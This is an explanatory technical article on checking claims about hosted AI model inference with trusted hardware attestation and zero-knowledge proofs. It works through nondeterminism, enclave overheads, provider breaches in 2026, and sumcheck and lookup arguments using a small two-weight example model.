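# Trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation as ways to verify AI models

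## What has to be proved about a model, and to whom

Most people use large language models through a hosted service, in which a company runs the model on machines it owns or rents and returns text in response to a prompt. The text alone does not identify the model that wrote it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists other things a user cannot tell, including whether the company ran the model at lower numerical precision than advertised, cut the answer short, or made the random choices as promised. Verification of AI models means attaching evidence to a claim about a computation, so that someone who did not run the computation can check the claim. The easiest evidence would be a copy of the model, but the owner of a valuable model will rarely hand one over. Trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation are three ways to verify a claim without giving the user a copy.

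Users have some reason to ask for evidence, because the same open-weight model (one that anyone may download) performs differently from one hosting company to the next, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Prompt templates, compression, serving software and rounding noise could all explain the differences, so a drop in quality does not by itself prove that a host is cheating. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 studies of hosted-model security in *From Models to Services* and found that customers cannot on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider, because the provider has to build them in.

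### The inference claim

Running a trained model on an input goes by the name of inference. The prover is the party that makes a claim about such a run, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Solberg writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

W stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. The prompt is x and the output is y. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and r is the sampling randomness, the random numbers the server uses to draw one of those tokens. F is the whole procedure that computes y from W, x and r, including its rules for rounding and for stopping.

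Checking the equation is useful only if the server does not choose r. Otherwise, it could rerun the prompt with different values of r and select among the answers, all of which would satisfy the equation. (At "temperature 0" the server always takes the most probable token, so r has no effect.) A public record must also fix the weights W in advance, because a prover who can choose them afterwards can choose weights that produce the text it has already sent.

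The running example is a small model with two weights, W = (3, 5). Its function F multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds the results. On the input x = (4, 2), the output is 3·4 + 5·2 = 22, with no randomness involved. Most of the computation in real models consists of sums of this form, with thousands of terms and many layers. The prover must convince a verifier that 22 is the correct output without revealing the weights 3 and 5.

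### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, gives the example of a database owner who publishes a hash of the whole database and then answers queries about it. The hash lets the person asking check that every answer comes from the same database. Likewise, a developer who has published the hash of the weights (3, 5) cannot later pass off (3, 6) as the same model.

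A commitment is a short published value that binds its author to one exact set of data. A bare hash does this well, but it doesn't reliably hide the data. If the data were the pair (3, 5), anyone could discover it by hashing (0, 0), (0, 1) and so on until the result matched. Guessing a model's billions of weights this way is infeasible, but someone who already has a candidate file, such as a stolen one, can hash it to confirm that it matches. A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random string into the data before hashing. Solberg's system commits with a plain Merkle root, which is made by hashing the data in blocks and then hashing those hashes together until only one remains. This is an advantage for an open model because anyone with the weights can recompute the root.

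A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed a given message. Russinovich and colleagues call this a basic kind of proof, since it shows knowledge of the secret key without revealing it. A signature establishes who vouches for a message but not whether the message is true, so a developer can sign a false statement about a model's output.

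Signatures are still needed because a commitment is only a string, which doesn't identify a model by itself. If an auditor tests a set of weights and signs a statement that links the weights' commitment to the model's name, a user can connect a later proof about that commitment to the model the auditor tested. Without some such link, the user doesn't know which weights the proof is about. Attestation puts the signing key inside a chip, which signs a statement of what software it loaded.

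### Four claims and the parties to them

Verifying a model can mean checking any of four claims. Three concern integrity, the assurance that a machine did the computation as stated. The fourth concerns confidentiality, the assurance that secret inputs stay secret.

| Claim | Kind | Usual prover | Usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model gave this output | Integrity | Developer or data-centre operator | User |
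| This model scored this on a test | Integrity | Developer | Auditor or regulator |
| This model came from this data and this much computation | Integrity | Developer | Regulator or rival state |
| Nobody but the owner saw the weights | Confidentiality | Data-centre operator | Developer |

The developer trains the model and normally owns the weights. The data-centre operator owns the machines and is often a different company, whose staff have physical access to the servers. The developer is therefore the worried party in the last row, though it is the suspect in the first three. An auditor is an outside body that tests the model, and a regulator can demand such tests by law. A rival state is the hardest verifier to satisfy because it assumes that the other side will cheat if it can, and it will not accept auditors, or perhaps chips, from that side.

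A claim about a test score combines an inference claim for each question with a rule for marking the answers. The developer could cheat by leaving out questions the model answered badly. It could also train on the questions if it saw them beforehand, so a good test may need to hide both the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

In a training claim, the weights are the output of a computation that may have run for months. A limit on computation is hard to prove, because evidence that one training run took place doesn't show that a second one did not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two things states would have to check. The first is that declared uses of AI chips were as described, including how models and outputs were produced and what evaluations found. The second is that there were no undeclared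 uses, in either known or hidden data centres. An equation like y = F(W, x, r) can help only with the declared uses. Baker and colleagues also require that the checks protect models, data and code from theft, so integrity has to be proved without breaching confidentiality.

Checking y cannot reveal whether a model's weights have been stolen, because copying them does not change the model's outputs. Assurance of confidentiality has to come from how the owner arranged the computation. Under any arrangement, the outputs still carry information about the weights. Someone who knows that the small model turns (4, 2) into 22 and (1, 0) into 3 can solve for both weights.

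### Why the same prompt can give two answers

Even a verifier who has the weights cannot always check an output by running the model again, because ordinary software can produce a different output when everyone is honest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies placed Feynman's birth in Queens and eight in New York City. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a tiny difference at one point can change everything after it.

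The cause is rounding. Models normally compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions affects the result. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order varies. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the batch's size. To add one row of four numbers, a kernel may split the row between two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). Given four such rows, it assigns whole rows to each unit and computes ((a + b) + c) + d for each row.

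Suppose a = 1000, b = c = d = 4, and every sum is rounded to three significant digits. The first order gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. In the second order, rounding removes each 4 as it is added, so the sum stays at 1000.

A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, and the answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in a school-mathematics test. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the number and type of GPUs also affect the answers.

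If honest runs on the same inputs can give different results, a verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a cheat can hide within that margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes some ways to exploit it, such as hiding messages in the choice of tokens, altering the software, and slipping unreported work into a batch. Exact checking removes the margin, but it requires determinism, meaning that the same inputs give the same bits every time.

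The usual remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. This is slower because it rules out the fastest way of dividing the work. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job that took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved deterministic version. Zhao and colleagues put the loss of throughput at up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a deterministic answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

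Later work in 2026 reduced the slowdown considerably. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels, run each prompt's first stage alone and then pad every batch to one fixed size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324% over batch-invariant kernels. Padding works well on busy servers but wastes most of the computation on idle ones. Xin and colleagues fix in advance the few values that the software uses to select its kernels. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its rival vLLM. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into a very large model and describes the overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) as minimal, without giving an overall figure. The studies measure different things on different models, so their figures can't be compared directly, but a heavy slowdown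 no longer looks unavoidable.

An inference engine's "deterministic mode" does not always make its computation exactly repeatable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts an engine as deterministic only if the same model, set-up, prompt and starting random state always give bit-for-bit identical raw scores for every candidate token, however the server schedules the work. On one Llama model, vLLM's mode passed all their tests. On a small Gemma model, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes failed in every category, and vLLM's scores matched in none of the 90 comparisons that varied how the server split up the prompt. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs slower than the standard engines. Their definition covers only repeatability, so a server running the wrong model could still meet it.

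Cankaya instead leaves the serving software unchanged and argues that most of the apparent randomness is determined by conditions that nobody recorded. If the prover records the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, the way it split the model across GPUs and the batch size at each step, a verifier can reproduce the output bit for bit. The exceptions were a few kernels in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya's emulator, running on ordinary processors, exactly reproduced the intermediate results of blocks of a small Qwen model. Recording the batch size can also help expose unreported extra requests, which would leave no trace in the output if the kernels were batch-invariant.

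Cryptographic proofs are stricter still because they establish relations between integers. Solberg's prover therefore works on an integer model, a version in which every step is exact integer arithmetic, and the server has to run that version. The two-weight example already uses only integers, so adding 12 and 10 gives 22 in either order.

Each method requires the verifier to trust something different. With trusted hardware, the verifier must trust the maker of the chip that signs. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier must trust certain mathematical assumptions and the code that implements the proof system. In secure multiparty computation, several parties each hold a random-looking piece of the weights, and the verifier must trust them not to pool their pieces.

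## Trusted hardware: a chip signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Engineers often call it an enclave, and cloud companies sell access to enclaves as confidential computing. The chip signs a statement of what it loaded into the enclave. The user checks that statement instead of repeating the computation, so rounding differences between honest runs do not affect the check.

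A typical server combines a main processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD with NVIDIA GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the CPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPUs.

### One request, from boot to answer

A developer might run its model in another company's data centre, storing an encrypted copy of the weights on the data centre's disks and keeping the decryption key on its own server.

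The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. As the machine loads, Intel's firmware, the low-level software that comes with the chip, hashes its initial contents. This hash is the first measurement. Each later piece of software, such as the core of the operating system, goes into a running record before it starts, by the rule

new record = H(old record, H(software))

where H is a hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which the pieces loaded. A malicious program that loads late can add to the record, but it cannot remove what is already there.

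The GPUs also boot into a confidential mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe a remote check that covers both the virtual machine and the GPU, each with its own signed document. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the chain of evidence proves valid.

Software inside the virtual machine then makes a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory. It requests a quote, Intel's name for the signed statement, from the CPU. The quote contains the measurements, the firmware versions and a short field that the virtual machine fills with a hash of both its new public key and a random number the developer has just sent. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old quote, and the public key ties the quote to this virtual machine.

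A verifier can trust a signature only as much as the evidence about who holds the key. Intel therefore issues a certificate for each processor, confirming that the signing key belongs to a genuine Intel chip. A chain of certificates links that certificate to a single root key, whose public half Intel publishes. NVIDIA keeps a similar chain for its GPUs.

The developer's server now checks the evidence. It follows both chains up to the makers' root keys, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and rejects firmware with known faults or a machine in debugging mode. It then compares the measurements with the expected values, which anyone can calculate if the source code is public and always builds to the same file. If every check passes, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this virtual machine can recover it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and copies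 them to the GPUs over encrypted links.

A user's software can also check a quote and then encrypt the prompt for the virtual machine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services in which a small program called a proxy decrypts each request inside the enclave and passes it to the model server, which runs the model on the GPUs. The answer leaves the enclave encrypted. The operator can still see how much data passes and when, but should not be able to read any of it.

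### What the signature covers

Suppose the small model with weights (3, 5) runs in this way and returns 22 for the input (4, 2). The quote shows that a genuine processor with specific firmware loaded software with a specific hash, and that this software holds a specific key. It doesn't contain the input (4, 2) or the output 22. The measurements may also omit the weights, because they are usually loaded after boot from a separate file.

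To connect the quote to the output, the software must also hash the weights when they arrive and reject any file that does not match the developer's published commitment. After computing 22, it must sign a record containing the commitment, the input and the output, using the secret key whose public half is in the quote. The verifier can then reason that only the measured software holds this key, that this software signs only results it has computed, and that 22 therefore came from the committed weights.

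The middle step of that argument depends on the code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a program does what it is told, provided the program is correctly constructed. Attestation cannot show that the program meets this condition. If a programmer forgot to make the program check the weights file, the operator could load (3, 6), and the model would return 24 with a valid signature. The measurements would also match, because the chip did load the faulty program. Someone has to read the source code to rule this out.

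Measurements also reflect the software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to take control of the running software, a new quote will normally show the same hashes as before.

A valid signature also doesn't stop a developer from rerunning a test question and showing only the best answer, unless the auditor supplies the random seed and the program includes it in the signed record. Attested training, in which the signed record links the weights to the data and code that produced them, likewise depends on what the program includes in that record.

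### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who accepts a quote is relying on quite a long list of people.

| Party | What it could do if careless or dishonest |
|---|---|
| Chip designers (Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA) | Leave a flaw or a back door in the isolation |
| Chip manufacturer | Alter the design in production, or copy secret keys |
| Keeper of the root signing keys | Certify a fake chip, whose quotes would look genuine |
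| Firmware authors | Admit the operator to the enclave, or record false measurements |
| Authors of the software in the enclave | Leak prompts, or sign wrong outputs |
| Publisher of the expected measurements | Approve a faulty or malicious version |
| Whoever has physical custody of the server | Tamper with the hardware |

One company may fill several of these roles, and one failure can be enough to break the chain of trust. Trusting Intel does not help much if NVIDIA's part is faulty, because the weights and the prompts both pass through the GPUs. The chain also depends on nobody being able to forge the makers' signatures.

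The enclave can contain more software to trust than it seems. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out that TDX requires the verifier to trust a complete operating system and its services. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, which can run on a much smaller support library. Chrapek and colleagues still found TDX considerably easier to work with, especially for complicated workloads, which include AI serving software.

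Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 undermined attestation on Intel and AMD server chips. Yet Asad and Grunseid say confidential computing keeps out people with physical access, and companies often present it this way. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a further physical attack, by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. On Intel's chips, the attack could make a virtual machine that the attacker controls pass the remote check as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. A data-centre operator already has both, though a remote hacker would struggle to get them.

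Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products are not designed to stop someone who tampers with the hardware, and that the data centre's physical security has to prevent this. That is a fair answer for a customer who worries about hackers or a curious administrator and whose server sits in a well-guarded building. It doesn't help a verifier who suspects the building's owner, such as a state inspecting a rival's data centre.

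Researchers have suggested stronger remedies for that case. A sealed enclosure could detect an attempt to open it and erase the keys inside, as the hardware modules that store banks' keys already do. Open hardware designs would let outsiders search for flaws and back doors. Caliptra, a project started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, has published such a design for the part of a chip that anchors its attestation. An open design makes the designer's work easier to check, but users must still trust the manufacturer, because it is hard to tell whether a finished chip follows the published design.

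### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid have made the most detailed measurements on recent hardware. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in finding a low overhead, but their design is careful. On a single server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, they ran each workload twice using the same disks and GPUs, once with the confidential modes of the CPU and GPUs on and once with them off.

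Inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput when the software was configured well, and 30 to 40% when it was configured badly. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer, or 24% longer when the software used FP8, an 8-bit number format.

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from communication, because data and commands have to cross encrypted links between the CPU and each GPU, and between GPUs.

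A CPU directs a GPU by sending it kernels to run. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The serving program vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, and each step produces one more token for every request in the batch. An extra 12 microseconds per submission would add about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, which cut throughput by a third.

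Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of kernels in advance (NVIDIA calls this a CUDA graph) and launching it with one command. In a synthetic test without a serving program, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long without a CUDA graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Another avoidable loss arises when the GPU sends each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step while the token is being copied. With the standard version of SGLang, confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy to finish, and an eight-billion-parameter model serving 64 requests at once lost 38.9% of its throughput. With a patch that moves the copying to a separate worker, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in one series of tests and at most 6.5% in another. These figures don't isolate the patch's effect, because the second model is much larger and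 a fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal mode.

The links between GPUs are harder to deal with. If two GPUs split the small model, one computes 3·4 = 12 and the other 5·2 = 10, and they must exchange these numbers to get 22. Large models split this way need such exchanges at every layer. In confidential mode the GPUs encrypt this traffic, which has slowed the links by 10 to 18%.

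No patch removes this overhead, but the operator can lower it by reducing the number of exchanges. The model MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% of its throughput when it was spread over eight GPUs and 1.5% over four, and the four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight. The loss is largest for short answers because the heaviest exchanges happen while the model reads the prompt. It was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. But single runs are noisy. Another run at 2,048 tokens gave 4.8%, and two sets of five repeats had medians of 2.8% and 3.6%, so 3% is a better estimate than either single run. Training has a higher overhead because it needs large exchanges all the time, with no long stretch of low-overhead steps to bring down the average.

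All of these figures come from one server, whereas the largest models train on many. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data for another server has to go through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid explain this problem but did not measure it, and they also left out the time that booting and attestation take. The 10 to 13% overhead is therefore not a reliable estimate for confidential training at the frontier.

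Measured losses vary on the H100, NVIDIA's previous generation of data-centre GPU. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger throughput gaps of 17.7% for a Mistral model and 21.1% for a larger Qwen model. Those tests used a server with one H100, rented from Google's cloud, with requests arriving at a fixed rate.

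Those percentages use the confidential throughput as the base. Relative to normal throughput, the base that Asad and Grunseid use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. The Qwen model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode, so an operator who measured only at low load would buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

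They did not trace the cause. A single GPU has no traffic with other GPUs, so the B200 results suggest that the serving software was the cause, but this is a guess because the chips are different. The studies do support the conclusion that a competent operator can run confidential inference on one server with modest overhead, and that an operator who just switches it on may have ten times as much overhead.

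### Who uses it in 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere began offering confidential inference in Model Vault, its service for customers who want a dedicated copy of its models. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the confidential version combines TDX or SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's GPUs and costs no more than the standard one. Cohere has registered the expected measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, which compares them with what boots, so Intel both makes the chip and checks the evidence.

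Cohere also plans to publish its serving software, so that auditors can look for code that logs or leaks data. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens at every request or only at boot, which matters to a customer who wants evidence about one answer.

The largest laboratories seem to be at an earlier stage, still some way from running ordinary customers' requests in enclaves. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on the subject.

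Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice have made enclaves their selling point. They use the hardware to back up a promise not to store prompts and answers after handling a request (zero data retention). Most other hosts ask customers to take that promise on trust.

The security company Dragos tested how well AI services keep prompts private. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that from July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing bait, or "canaries", in the form of unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used a key, someone must have read the prompt it came from. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that services ignored customers' zero-retention settings and that three providers had been breached. None of the three knew until Dragos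 told them.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Dragos did not name the breached providers, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that, as of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the ones it removed. Miller, relying on a post on X, says the removed providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

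Although Phala runs only enclaves, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave's protection. Miller concludes that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft. This is plausible, but the campaign didn't test it, because Dragos caught people using stolen keys and did not set out to break a working enclave.

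Three providers are also too few to show whether enclave-based hosts are more or less secure than the rest, and together they handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. An unused bait key doesn't prove that a prompt stayed private, because a thief who read the prompt but didn't use the key would have set off no alarm. The campaign is better evidence against relying on promises, because the requests stolen in two of the breaches included some labeled zero-retention.

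Another incident that month involved an enclave that was switched on. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the enclave. According to Miller, the hardware worked as intended. NEAR AI had set no password on SGLang's administrative controls, and a bug in its proxy let an outside request reach them.

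NEAR AI's code and settings were public, so outsiders could have caught this. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, nearly did. It had reviewed every version of the software since July. In August it noted that the controls required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching them. But it missed the bug in the proxy and the fact that one of the controls could run code.

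Volunteers do most of this work. Miller knows of only one professional audit, which the firm zkSecurity did in 2025. It covered dstack, software that Phala's and NEAR AI's services both build on. Miller knows of no provider that offers a reward for finding flaws in its private inference.

Venice, which resells private inference, shows that an enclave can work as designed while the system around it remains insecure. Venice's server passes each user's encrypted prompt to the enclave, along with the key for encrypting the answer, which is sent outside the encrypted message. A researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its server, could substitute a different key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

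## Zero-knowledge proofs: how a model's output becomes a checkable proof

With an enclave, the user has to trust the chip, the program and whoever configured them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the user check the result itself. The prover runs the model and computes a file from the run, which anyone can test against the prompt, the output and the published commitment to the weights. The user doesn't need to know who owned the machine or whether somebody tampered with it, because a file from an incorrect run fails the test.

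Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability, however the prover cheats. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define "nothing" using a simulator, a program that has no access to the weights but produces transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. If such a program exists, a real transcript can't contain anything useful about the weights, since the verifier could have produced it alone. Unlike a real prover, the simulator may choose the verifier's random questions in advance. If real provers could do this, anybody could forge proofs.

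*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies these definitions to a hosted model. The adversary is a provider who may swap the model, compress it, invent the output or forge the proof. The weights and intermediate values stay hidden from the verifier and outside auditors, but the provider still reads the prompt, as in any ordinary service. Soundness therefore protects the user, while zero knowledge protects the developer. A system can have one without the other. Solberg's prover, for example, is sound but does not hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

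### From a model to equations

The weights of a real model are fractions such as 0.75 and 1.25. Multiplying both by 4 gives 3 and 5, the weights of the running example, and the output 22 then stands for 22/4 = 5.5. A whole model converts to integers in much the same way. Solberg stores each weight as an integer from −127 to 127, with one power of two as the scale for each column of a weight matrix. All the terms of a sum then share a scale, so the program can add them exactly. It rounds only afterwards, when it reduces the result to a manageable size.

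The integer model's definition must also specify every choice that ordinary software leaves open. If two tokens tie for the highest score, Solberg's version takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary. The definition also includes a stopping rule, because without one the beginning of any valid answer would itself be valid, and a server could cut its replies short.

Next, the prover writes the run as equations in a finite field. For a prime p, this field is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 is 9, and −4 is the same as 97. Division also works, and 1/4 is 76 because 4·76 = 304 = 3·101 + 1. Fields are useful because a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d roots in them, and almost every step below relies on this.

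The trace is the prover's record of every value the run produces. For the small model, the equations are a = 3·4, b = 5·2 and y = a + b. A verifier with the trace could check them one by one, but the trace contains the weights, and for a large model it is enormous.

When the answer is hundreds of tokens long, the prover can feed the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass and show that each token follows from the ones before it, instead of retracing how the server generated them one at a time. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished sequence. Expressing the generation itself as equations would require either a number of equations that grows with the square of the sequence's length or a computationally demanding simulation of computer memory.

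### Why the equations must not wrap around

Modulo 101, the numbers 22 and 123 are the same, and a dishonest prover can exploit this. Suppose the small model's next step divides 22 by 4 and rounds down. As an equation, this is

22 = 4c + s

where c is the quotient and the remainder s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The honest values are c = 5 and s = 2. But c = 81 and s = 1 also satisfy the equation modulo 101, since 4·81 + 1 = 325 = 3·101 + 22. The prover could carry on with 81 in place of 5, and every later equation would still hold. Requiring c to lie between 0 and 24 closes the gap, because 4c + s is then at most 99, which is too small to wrap, and only the honest pair remains.

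The earlier system zkLLM avoids the problem by using a field so large that no intermediate value comes near its size. Solberg instead uses the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, a little over two billion, because numbers of that size fit in one machine word and a GPU handles them quickly. A single sum in a large model can reach about a quarter of this prime, so every equation needs limits on its values that keep both sides below the prime.

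These limits are easy to forget, and omitting one has serious consequences. Before Solberg added a limit on one kind of shift, a random search during development found false values that passed the checks. Another equation, written in the more obvious way, would have let a prover change every token that a small test model generated. The proofs would still have been valid, because the fault was in the equations, not the cryptography.

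### Matrix products and the sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, lets a verifier check a sum of products, such as 3·4 + 5·2, without adding it up.

The prover turns the weights (3, 5) into the line w(X) = 3 + 2X, which equals 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1. The input (4, 2) becomes v(X) = 4 − 2X in the same way. The claim that the model's output is 22 is now the claim that

w(0)·v(0) + w(1)·v(1) = 22

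The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

g(X) = 12 + 2X − 4X²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 12 + 10 = 22. The prover could still have made g up, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say r = 7, and compares g with the true product there. The prover's polynomial gives g(7) = 12 + 14 − 196 = −170, which is 32 modulo 101. The true product is w(7) · v(7) = 17 · (−10) = −170, which is also 32 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

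Now suppose the prover claims 23. Because g(0) + g(1) = 22, it has to send a different polynomial h, also of degree at most 2, with h(0) + h(1) = 23. The difference h − g is not zero everywhere, so it has at most two roots. The cheat goes undetected only if r is one of them, which has probability at most 2/101.

A prover can reach this limit but can't exceed it. The polynomial h(X) = 38 + 14X + 34X² has h(0) + h(1) = 38 + 86 = 124, which is 23 modulo 101, and it agrees with g only at 2 and 3. At r = 7 it gives 85 instead of 32, so the verifier rejects. The prover must send h before learning r, because a prover who knew that r would be 7 could have built an h that agrees with g at 7.

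A 2% chance of getting away with it is far too high, and longer sums make it worse. A sum of a million products needs a polynomial in 20 variables and takes 20 rounds like the one above, because each round fixes one variable and halves the number of terms. With n rounds and polynomials of degree d, the chance that a false claim survives is at most

nd / |F|

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Twenty rounds of degree 2 give 40/|F|. With a prime of two billion, that is about 2 in 100 million, which is still too high if a cheat can keep trying. Provers in small fields therefore take the random numbers from an extension field, whose elements are groups of ordinary field elements with their own rule for multiplication. Groups of four give Solberg a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, and the chance drops to about 2 in 10³⁶.

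The same idea works for whole matrices. The verifier picks one random point, where the value of the product's polynomial combines all the entries, and the two parties run one sumcheck there instead of checking each entry separately. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Once the prover has the product, its work in the sumcheck grows only in proportion to the number of entries and takes a few million steps, so proving this part of the model takes less computation than running it.

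Each sumcheck ends with a claim about the layer's inputs, and the sumcheck for the previous layer starts from that claim. The prover works backwards this way from the output to the prompt.

### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck works well on low-degree polynomials, but every layer of a language model needs exponentials, square roots and rounding, which are not low-degree polynomials.

| Step | What it does in the model | What the prover shows |
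|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Brings a large sum back to a small number | The quotient and remainder lie in their allowed ranges |
| Activation (such as SiLU or GELU) | Applies a fixed curve to each value | The input and output form a row of a table |
| Normalization | Rescales a token's values to a standard size | The sum of squares is right, and a table gives its inverse square root |
| Softmax | Turns scores into proportions that add up to 1 | A table gives the exponentials, and a division by their sum is right |
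| Choice of token at temperature 0 | Takes the token with the highest score | No other token's score is higher |

A lookup argument is a proof that every value in a long list appears in a fixed table. For an activation function, the table holds each possible input with its correct output. Wang's tables have 65,536 rows, and each lookup requires one equation. Approximating these functions with polynomials would let errors build up. With the tables, a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, rose by less than 0.0001.

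Solberg uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which turns membership of a table into an equation between sums of fractions. Take the condition that a remainder must be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and suppose the trace contains the remainders 2, 1 and 2. The prover states how often each row of the table occurs, and the verifier picks a random number Z. The equation to check is

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 2) = 1/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 2)

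If one of the remainders were 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), which no combination of terms on the right can match, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z. For long lists, the prover adds up the fractions and proves the totals with further sumchecks. To look up a pair, such as an input and its output, the prover first merges the two into one number using another random number.

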